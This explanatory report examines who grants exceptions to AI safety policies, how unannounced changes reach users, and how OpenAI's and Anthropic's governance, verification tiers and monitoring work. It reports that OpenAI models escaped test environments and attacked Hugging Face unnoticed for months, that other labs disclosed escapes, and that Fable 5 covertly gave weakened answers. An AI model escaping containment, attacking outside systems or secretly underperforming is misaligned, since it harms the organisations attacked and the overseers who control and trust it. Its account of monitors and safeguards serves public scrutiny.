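# Who decides exceptions to AI safety policies, and how unannounced policy changes affect users

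## What rules do AI companies set, and what counts as an exception or a quiet change?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop large AI models and sell access to them. Most people use a model through a chat app. Businesses build models into their own products through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Governments regulate parts of this trade, but the companies write most of the everyday rules about what customers may use a model for, which countries get service, how the model should behave and what tests come before a release. They can also waive, interpret or rewrite those rules.

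### The layers of rules

The rules sit in several places, and a single request can fall under all of them at once.

| Layer | Public? | Whom it binds | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Yes | The customer and the company | The company, within contract and consumer law |
| Usage policy (permitted and forbidden uses) | Yes | Every user, by way of the terms | The company |
| List of supported regions | Yes | Customers, and anyone to whom they pass on access | The company |
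| Description of model behaviour | At some companies | Nobody outside the company; it guides training | The company |
| Safety framework (testing for severe risks) | At the leading developers | The company | The company, though some laws now require one |
| Technical safeguards | In outline | Everyone whose requests pass through them | The company, without editing any text |
| Private contracts | Rarely | The parties | The parties, by agreement |

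The terms of service are a contract that incorporates other documents. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include the company's usage policy, so anyone who opens an account for Claude, Anthropic's family of models, agrees to both. Anthropic's terms for schools incorporate the usage policy, the list of supported regions and a set of product-specific terms "by reference". These linked documents can change after a customer has agreed to them. An older version of Anthropic's commercial terms stated that the company could update the usage policy. Some government buyers order through the reseller Carahsoft, and their orders include a fixed copy of Anthropic's policies as they stood on the order's start date, though the rules may later change for other customers.

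Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to Claude, including people using another company's product with Claude inside it. It bans some uses for everybody, such as developing weapons, and adds conditions for risky ones such as medical advice. Anthropic can warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user it suspects of a violation. Giving someone access from an unsupported region also violates the policy, so it can bring the same penalties.

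OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's "constitution" are a different kind of document. They set out how a model should treat instructions and possible harms, and customers don't sign them. They describe the behaviour that training aims for, but the trained model may not always behave that way.

Safety frameworks are AI companies' promises about their own conduct. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and nine specify conditions for halting a deployment. All twelve provide for revisions. The frameworks began as voluntary, but California now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

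Technical safeguards determine what happens to a request in practice. The main ones are classifiers, automated checks that read a model's inputs and outputs and block some of them. In a post on the cybersecurity safeguards of its model Fable 5, Anthropic sorts security requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign, and describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. Anthropic can widen or narrow this margin without changing the wording of its usage policy, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

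### Four ways a rule can give way

An exception lifts or loosens a rule for one customer, use or release while the rule still applies to everyone else. Under its usage policy, for example, Anthropic may agree different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate. A company can also make an exception in how it enforces a rule without changing the rule itself. In verification programmes, vetted customers apply for looser safeguards, but the usage policy, on paper, still covers them in full.

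Sometimes no one grants an exception because the company reads the rule as not covering the case. Anthropic forbids users to look for vulnerabilities in a system without its owner's authorisation, but the ban does not cover research on systems that the user owns, operates or has permission to test. Someone must decide whether the ban covers a given piece of work, and that decision need not be made public. What a rule covers can also change while its wording stays the same. Fable 5's classifiers aim to block "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, which means finding flaws that other widely available models could not find. As those models improve, finding the same flaw should move from blocked to allowed.

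Companies also rewrite their rules, and they announce some changes more openly than others. When Anthropic added a section on hacking and network compromise to its usage policy in 2025, it announced the addition and explained that it still supported finding flaws with the owner's consent. Its help pages change with less notice. In July 2026, a page titled *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* described a verification programme with a single level of access. By October, the same address led to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which had three levels and different conditions. Anthropic flagged that change and dated it October 6. The page still showed that date after Anthropic added Mythos 5.2, a model released in November, to the list of covered models. Keeping a help page current is reasonable, but Anthropic's offer of email notice covers changes to its usage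 policy and several contract documents, not help pages. A customer who relied on the July wording would therefore have needed to keep a copy. A worse case is a silent revision, in which a company makes a material change to a published commitment and does not identify it in its own account of the revision.

Finally, a company can change its system without changing its written policy. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts these changes by where they happen: in the model itself, in the systems around it (classifiers, hidden instructions, the routing of requests), or in the surface users interact with, such as when a provider swaps models mid-session. The paper calls a change silent if it materially affects what users get and the provider does not publicly tie it to a named version and date. A retuned classifier can therefore be a silent change even if the underlying model is identical.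 Many system changes are not silent. For example, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives August 6, 2026 as the date of an update to the biology classifier.

An episode from June 2026 does not fit neatly into these categories. Anthropic had built Fable 5 to give less effective help with some requests about developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Willison, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, relayed the company's apology to *Wired* and its decision to make the safeguard visible. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, so this was hardly a silent update in Abraham and Bucknall's sense. But users who received a weakened answer had no way to know it was weakened. Public disclosure is separate from notice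 to the user, and a company can provide either one alone.

### One request, three customers

Suppose a security researcher asks Claude to find a flaw in a piece of software.

If the researcher is an ordinary user, the terms require an account in a supported region. Whether the usage policy allows the work then depends on permission, so researchers may check their own programs but not probe a stranger's server. A copy of someone else's open-source library on the researcher's laptop is probably a system that the researcher "operates", but the policy isn't explicit about this. Permission can't be reliably verified in a chat window, so the classifiers sort requests mainly by the kind of work involved.

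Users can scan source code for vulnerabilities with Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. But a request may fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, if the user supplies a binary (the compiled form of a program, which people cannot easily read) or asks for an exploit (working code that takes advantage of a vulnerability). Anthropic tells users of the more capable Fable models to expect high fallback rates in security work.

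In Claude's own apps, the researcher would see a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. The cause can be harder to find, because the classifiers also read files, stored memory and search results, any of which can trigger a switch. The API does not switch models automatically. The request stops with a reason code unless the developer has set up a fallback, so someone working in another company's coding tool depends on what that company chooses to display. Anthropic also says it is factoring "account trust signals" into its safeguards, but does not list them. Two ordinary users could therefore send the same request, get different treatment and have no way to find out why.

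A notice can also mislead users about whether they broke a rule. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Anthropic's coding tool about patterns in some new configuration options and getting a message that the request appeared to violate the usage policy. Under Anthropic's current policy, however, a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

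Verified customers are subject to the same usage policy as other customers, but the classifiers applied to their requests are adjusted. At Anthropic, the lowest tier covers triaging and validating vulnerabilities, the middle tier adds exploit development, and the top tier is for testing systems such as power grids. Extortion and denial-of-service attacks are forbidden in all three. Individuals can get only the lowest tier, so a freelancer who wants a working exploit will be blocked where an approved testing firm would not.

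Approval under the programme covers work on the customer's own code. A security firm that examines a client's code needs separate approval for that service, even though the usage policy requires only the client's permission. A firm with permission but no separate approval can therefore comply with the policy and still break the programme's terms.

Verified customers know more than ordinary users because Anthropic emails them a decision and shows their approved tier in a portal. But Anthropic warns that approved customers will still meet some mistaken blocks, and it keeps "sole discretion" to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. The programme's help page also lists Opus 5.5 among the models covered, while Anthropic's help page on model switching carries a note that Opus 5.5 is not available in the programme.

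OpenAI has a similar arrangement. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, early in 2026 requests that looked like security work could go to an older model, GPT-5.2, while vetted defenders got fewer refusals for tasks such as "vulnerability identification and triage". By August, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* described two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, with specialised security models reserved for Red.

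A government agency's red team, staff who attack systems to test them, can apply to Anthropic's verification programme much as a company's would. It must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A government customer can also use a contract that changes the use restrictions themselves. That raises the question of whether the researcher needs the owner's permission at all, rather than whether a classifier lets the request through.

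The public record only partly answers that question. Anthropic's late-2025 help page, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what a tailored contract might allow, but keeps the ban on "malicious cyber operations". It also lists what Anthropic weighs, including the agency's legal authorities and the degree of independent and democratic oversight. The exceptions clause in the current usage policy includes neither the example nor a list of bans that still apply. An agency might have legal authority to search a foreign network for flaws. Whether its contract could allow that would depend on Anthropic's judgment, and perhaps on whether a lawful state operation counts as malicious. An analyst inside the agency might learn the answer from internal guidance, but other Claude users would learn it only if Anthropic or the agency published the terms.

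### Who answers for the outcome?

Whether anyone must answer for these decisions is a question of accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the common one, since people often use the word for good conduct in general.

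Under this definition, accountability requires more than openness, because publishing information does not put the publisher in front of anyone who can question it. Consultation is not enough either, because it comes before a decision and accountability comes after. Bovens argues that without possible consequences, an explanation is just information that the actor chose to provide. Those consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity. Anthropic's post about its classifiers is therefore only transparency. The reversal of June 2026 comes closer to accountability, because a journalist obtained an explanation, users condemned the practice, and the company changed course. The press acted as an informal forum in this case, which happened to become public.

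Even a forum with real powers may struggle to find the right person to question. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. If Claude wrongly refuses the researcher's request, one group may have written the usage policy, another trained the classifier, and a third set the safety margin. A reviewer assigned the customer's tier, and the customer's own administrator may have forgotten to switch on the access.

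Bovens describes four ways that bodies holding an organisation to account can assign responsibility. They can hold the organisation responsible as a single body, make its head answer for everything, treat any member as answerable for the whole, or judge each person by what that person did. Courts often prefer to pursue the organisation, which avoids having to work out who did what. Judging individuals is fairer, but it requires knowledge of internal decisions that outsiders rarely have.

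Responsibility for an AI model can also be split between companies. Facchini (2026) points out in *Auditing a Moving Target* that accountability is based on the assumption that whoever explains a system also controls it. A firm that uses a rented model to screen job applicants has to answer for the results, but the provider decides when the model changes and may announce the change only in documents that it can edit at any time.

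Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, proposes naming people in advance to monitor how an organisation makes decisions and to correct its faults or recommend corrections. If the structure fails, it is then clear whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the harm. These overseers need to be both independent and well informed, but Thompson concedes that the two requirements conflict, since much of the knowledge they need comes from years inside the organisation and from friends who still work there.

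## Who inside a company decides?

Thompson's idea of naming overseers in advance has a partial counterpart at AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have published safety frameworks that identify some of the people and bodies involved in decisions about severe risk, such as whether to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The frameworks cover everyday exceptions much less. OpenAI's lists vetted access as one possible safeguard, so the design of a verification programme may be reviewed internally, but the framework doesn't identify who approves individual customers.

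### The chain of decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the "Critical" threshold brings a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also promises them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

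Before OpenAI releases a model, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper testing. If the model has crossed one, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protections against each and the risk that would remain. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

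The group only advises. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions. That person decides whether to release the model and how much of the remaining risk to accept. Leadership also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. Under the framework, leadership can also decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster".

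The board's Safety and Security Committee can require reports from leadership and review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them, but a release does not need the committee's prior consent. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, from April 2025, reported that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had left it. The article also noted that the new framework did not name the members of the advisory group, so outsiders could not learn from it whose advice leadership was taking or rejecting.

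A company exercises much of its discretion before anyone would need an exception. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the advisory group decides. The finding that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold rests on both test scores and "holistic judgment". Leadership then decides how much remaining risk is acceptable. If these judgements favour release, an executive who wants a model out on schedule doesn't need to waive a rule, and the release won't look like an exception to anyone.

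OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasoning for major releases, though it may redact them. Employees can request a summary of the tests and of the advisory group's recommendation. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, but OpenAI must publicly acknowledge doing so, stay more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise. OpenAI has no specific duty to announce that leadership has overruled the advisory group, although the published reasoning might reveal it.

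OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to satisfy Californian and European law, keeps this chain in place and refers readers to the older framework for it. The advisory group, several senior officers and executive leadership can propose changes to the new framework, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the board's safety committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which is weaker than approval, and OpenAI must publish a changelog with its justifications within 30 days. Changes to the Preparedness Framework follow the same path as a release decision, so leadership decides on the rules that constrain it unless the board steps in.

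### Anthropic and its trust

Anthropic has given a formal role to a body outside its management, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An early post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describes five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, and arrangements meant to keep them from having a financial interest in the company. Under the plan, the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, so its influence over a particular release would be indirect.

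The trust has since gained more direct powers. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and explain why it went ahead with them. Sometimes that explanation rests partly on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. Both the board and the trust must then approve, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Under OpenAI's framework, leadership can accept a similar argument without asking the board but must tell the public.

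In April 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to let the trust request outside review of a Risk Report and approve the company's choice of reviewers, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). The revision also guaranteed the trustees regular briefings. These changes partly address Thompson's concern that independent overseers know too little, though managers presumably still choose much of what the briefings cover.

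The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer to help implement the policy. Staff can report suspected violations. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded the reporting channels and added an informal way to ask about possible violations, which may suit employees who are unsure whether a rule applies.

In October 2024, after the policy's first year, Anthropic also published four of its own departures from it. These included finishing one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and leaving out of some tests basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that all four posed minimal risk, and it extended the testing interval to six months. Few organisations volunteer this much, but Anthropic itself found the lapses, judged them and rewrote the rule, and the entry doesn't identify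 anyone who approved the departures when they happened.

A later entry in the same log records that in February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a formal case that it had dealt with the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic conceded that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As test results become less decisive, it matters more who interprets them. Anthropic still published a report on sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for models of this strength.

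| Body | Who sits on it | What it can do | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI) | Employees chosen by leadership for one-year terms | Assess risk and recommend | Before each covered release, though leadership can go ahead without it |
| Leadership (OpenAI) | The chief executive or a designee | Make every final decision and accept remaining risk | At the point of decision |
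| Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI) | Board members | Require reports and review decisions; the full board can reverse them | When it chooses |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | Trustees insulated from financial interest in the company | Approve some decisions jointly with the board; request outside review and approve the reviewers | Before going ahead, if the case rests partly on marginal risk; otherwise through briefings and Risk Reports |

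### How much room other developers leave themselves

METR found accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks it compared, including those of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. It counted any stated intention to set up internal or external oversight, so a company can qualify without giving anyone a veto.

The frameworks differ more in how tightly they bind whoever decides. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta set conditions for halting both development and release, while xAI sets them only for release. Meta promises to stop developing a model if it reaches the critical threshold and "cannot be mitigated", so someone must first decide that no mitigation would work. Microsoft sorts models by qualitative descriptions of their capabilities, and defends this as a source of "important flexibility" while the science is young. xAI relies more on numbers, but says only that it "may utilize"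 its thresholds and procedures. Amazon leaves it to the team building the model to apply appropriate safeguards once the model crosses a threshold.

Some of this flexibility is reasonable, because a rigid numerical rule can be badly wrong when nobody is sure what the tests measure. But a company with flexible enough rules will seldom need to grant an exception, so a short list of exceptions is weak evidence that its rules are strict.

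### The warnings at OpenAI

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) gives the most detailed public evidence of how OpenAI's chart works in practice. Two employees emailed executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations.

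The Times reporters saw messages in which the employees described their worries. The claim that OpenAI took no extra precautions comes from the employees themselves, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the Times report. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) later gave the complaint some support. The company explained there that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. This confirms there was a gap, but not that executives understood it and chose to leave it open.

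No one knows whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack, but it might have caught the problem sooner. The breakout went unnoticed for months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

OpenAI's written policy lets any employee report a possible violation of the Preparedness Framework, and the company promises to investigate. But the two employees may not have been alleging a violation. The framework leaves room for judgement about how closely to monitor a model during testing, so executives could reject the warning without granting an exception. 凤凰网's account doesn't mention the advisory group or the board's safety committee.

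OpenAI employees quoted there said that many day-to-day security decisions fell to Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer. They described Altman as not deeply involved. Consistent with this, a single source told Axios in August that Brockman was becoming more involved at every level of the company while several other top executives left (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). The framework lets the chief executive delegate, so this may be how the system was meant to work. But these accounts don't settle whether Brockman is formally designated to make safety decisions or is simply the executive who is usually present.

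OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising them. Pusateri also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its security practices faster.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports a second set of complaints. Five people said that staff had taken security concerns to OpenAI's top leaders and its board, and that some of these concerns dated from before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some staff came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. If the five are right, the complaints reached the one body that could overrule management, though this doesn't show whether the directors thought them justified.

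These complaints were mostly about protecting OpenAI's secrets. Staff worried, for example, that anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI responded that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job".

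In August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, an OpenAI executive who oversees product development, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. If that is accurate, an executive who controlled staff could do in a month what employees had requested for years.

Outsiders with a security concern also found that it helped to know someone at the company. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, told the Times that his team had reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations. The report sat in OpenAI's official programme for such flaws until Wardle contacted friends at the company and Stuckey, who responded promptly. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid the team $500.

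### When OpenAI stopped

The same company also made a considerable sacrifice by slowing its own work, and this time its framework influenced the decision. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Staff had run the evaluations over the previous few days and reached the conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development, which Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described as required by the framework.

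OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. This was the first time it had paused parts of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face had already happened, so it is hard to say how much of this restraint came from the framework. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, but that it had shown how urgent they were.

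The 2025 framework calls for OpenAI to stop further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI let some Astra training continue under its new security requirements while many other workloads stayed paused. OpenAI was responsible for judging whether those requirements met the framework's standard.

The Next Web notes that OpenAI has not disclosed who made the August decision. A month earlier, the company had split up its Preparedness team, the group most closely associated with this kind of assessment, and given responsibility for biological and cyber risks to separate people in existing teams. Calcalist, drawing on a Financial Times report, quotes Brockman's defence that the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". That could well help the people building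 a model take safety into account. It also recreates the problem of many hands, because each risk has a named owner but, unless the advisory group answers for the overall judgement, it is unclear who does.

A less noticed change gave more power to people lower in the company. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The two employees who wrote to executives had to persuade someone to slow down, but now anyone who wants to continue has to show that the alert was false. The rule applies only after an alert, so it would not have helped employees who complained that the monitoring was missing.

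In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and set out stronger safeguards for its release. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that new protections had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, and the company suspended training of its most advanced models. On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers had raised safety concerns, 凤凰网 reported.

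OpenAI's executives rejected one warning to keep to a release date, and the company later abandoned a release because of another. The formal decision process could have produced either result. The attack on Hugging Face came between the two decisions and made ignoring the next warning much riskier, which may explain the difference better than anything in the framework.

### What leaks leave out

In all of these episodes, the people who could change the outcome were executives who controlled schedules and staff. None of the accounts shows the advisory group or the board forcing them to change course. This is consistent with the framework, which gives the group no veto and the board a power it may rarely need to use. The group or the board could also have intervened without the public learning of it.

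Leaks are a poor guide to how often executives reject good advice. An employee whose warning leads to a delay has little reason to call a reporter, while one whose warning changes nothing may have a strong reason, especially after an accident that seems to prove the warning right. Staff at a large company also raise many concerns, some of them mistaken, and the ones that become news stories are mostly those that came before a disaster. The OpenAI emails show that executives set aside a serious warning at least once, but not how often this happens.

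The bias can also run the other way, because some failures never leak. Employees risk their jobs by talking, and that risk may look larger since OpenAI dismissed three people in October 2026. Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the three blame their outspokenness about safety, which the company disputes. Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI wrote at length about the August pause, and Anthropic considered the shortfalls it published in 2024 to be minor.

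This evidence doesn't show that OpenAI makes worse decisions than its rivals. The Times reported that OpenAI's models account for the largest number of known cases of worrying behaviour, which naturally attracts reporters. But Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed escapes from test environments. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads a research nonprofit, called OpenAI's safety measures terrible and said the other companies were not much better. A company with few leaks may have sound procedures, loyal staff or less press attention.

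Better evidence exists, at least at OpenAI. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company has to document the reports that reach the advisory group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. Comparing those records with what leadership then did would show how often it followed the advice, including when nothing went wrong and nobody contacted a reporter. OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the records in full. The outside assessors it admitted in November 2026 have a different job, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes as evaluating model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems.

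## How do businesses and researchers get safeguards relaxed?

Customers who want looser safeguards usually start by filling in an application form, stating who they are, what work they do and how they protect their accounts. In 2025, Anthropic vetted these users by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it followed company policies and how well it protected information. By late 2026, Anthropic had an application portal, published criteria and target times for most decisions.

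### One model under two names

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model, and they cost the same. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic sells it to any paying customer. Mythos has looser safeguards, and customers have to apply to use it.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, security requests that Fable's classifiers flag usually fall back to Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests usually fall back to Opus 5. The biology filter catches a large share of questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, in fields such as virology, toxicology and drug design. Anthropic recommends against using Fable for professional biology research.

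The safeguards also seem to lower performance on ordinary technical work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the previous version of Fable scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, while the previous version of Mythos scored 60.9%. Since the two are the same model, the safeguards probably explain much of the gap, though some of it may be chance. Some of the gap may also come from security tasks that Anthropic means to redirect, rather than from tasks redirected by mistake. On a science benchmark, the 5.2 versions were less than a point apart.

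### Applying for access

Security professionals apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. All three of its tiers include Mythos 5.2.

| Access | Who can get it | What it is for | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Any paying customer | Reviewing code, patching known flaws, sorting security alerts | No application | No application |
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | No default limit | Two days |
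| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, including writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 | No target |

An owner or administrator applies on behalf of an organisation and supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Individuals show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside company, handles Anthropic's identity checks, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*.

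Applicants then describe their security work and attest to their own precautions. For Defense Access, an organisation must use multi-factor login and replace its API keys (the credentials programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days. Red Team Access adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. These conditions make sense if Anthropic is worried about account theft as well as dishonest applicants, because anyone who steals a verified account gets its looser safeguards.

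The higher tiers require evidence of past work. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team review with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and either a recent redacted work sample or a client reference. Applicants for Specialized Access must also explain what they can't do in the Red Team tier, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. An organisation that qualifies for a lower tier gets access to that tier while it waits.

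Biologists have a separate route, the Life Sciences Verification Program. Participants get Mythos with safeguards suited to professional research and development, while the model's other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled only the first participants when it introduced Mythos 5.1. By November, Anthropic was inviting biomedical research organisations to apply.

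OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is narrower in that it is for "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. A biologist without an institution has no obvious way to apply. In describing the program, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

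### What approval changes

Anthropic's September 2026 approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, shows how the earlier, single-level programme worked. In it, Anthropic tells the customer that it has adjusted the account's safeguards to allow the cyber uses described in the application. The only public copy is the one the recipient posted online.

On most business products, an administrator has to assign the access to particular staff or workspaces after the organisation is approved. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts towards the limit on users. If the organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the access until it is back within it. Approval relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a verified penetration tester who asks Mythos about virology still faces the biology safeguards.

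Anthropic monitors customers who get relaxed safeguards. The programme requires them to let Anthropic retain their data and, by default, also requires human review of requests that automated systems flag. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the consultancy Forrester's assessment of the June launch, called safety monitoring and potential government visibility "adjacent concepts". A security firm may have good reason to hesitate, because its requests can contain details of its own unpatched flaws.

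Some customers are exempt from data retention and can still use the programme. Anthropic is also preparing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which automated checks still run but the data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls. By default, the customer does any human review. This protects confidential work, but an organisation could then have both looser safeguards and less outside scrutiny of how it uses them.

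### Access through cloud providers

Many businesses buy AI models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They still apply to Anthropic for verification, and they link their cloud account so that the adjusted safeguards apply to it. On Google's Agent Platform, they must also accept a safety addendum and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support human review of flagged requests, so for now the programme is open there only to organisations with a retention exemption, which lets them avoid this monitoring. Other Bedrock customers have to wait, even if they are willing to be monitored.

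Cloud companies also grant exceptions. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service has had separate application forms for modified content filtering, which lets an approved customer weaken or turn off the filters that block prompts and answers, and modified abuse monitoring, which stops Microsoft from storing prompts for possible human review. Google's Vertex AI has let customers adjust many filters themselves, and some could ask for an exemption from the logging of prompts to detect abuse. Exceptions to filtering and to monitoring carry different risks, and a customer may need only one of them. A hospital may want nobody at Microsoft to read patient records but not need the model to answer more freely, while a company that moderates violent posts may need the filters off but not mind its prompts being stored.

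### Losing access, or never getting it

Anthropic's help page lists no renewal date for approved access, but the conditions can change after approval. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived API keys, and a workspace in the developer console stays inactive until it meets the requirements. A customer that ignores the deadline could therefore lose access without anyone reviewing its case again. Anthropic can also remove a customer that uses its access to serve clients without separate approval.

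Anthropic may email applicants for more information before deciding. Those it refuses keep access to the general models and can apply again after seven days. The help page doesn't describe an appeal to a different reviewer or commit Anthropic to giving reasons for a refusal, so applicants who get none have to guess which piece of evidence was too weak.

In an earlier version of the page, from October, Anthropic listed five considerations that might count against an organisation, including work outside the programme's defensive purpose and the legal environment in which the organisation operates. The company also said it was more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The later version leaves the list out. Anthropic may still apply all these considerations, but new applicants can't learn about them from the page. The omission matters most to applicants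 whose location or clients count against them, since better paperwork won't solve that problem.

### Why have tiers at all?

A firm hired to test a bank's defences may need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and a thief could use the same code. Blocking exploits for everyone would take a useful tool from the people fixing flaws, but allowing them for everyone would mean trusting millions of strangers not to misuse them. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's general models "block most cyber work" for this reason, but that defenders need the most powerful capabilities. Carter and Butchello, writing from outside the AI companies, make a proposal for biology in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026).

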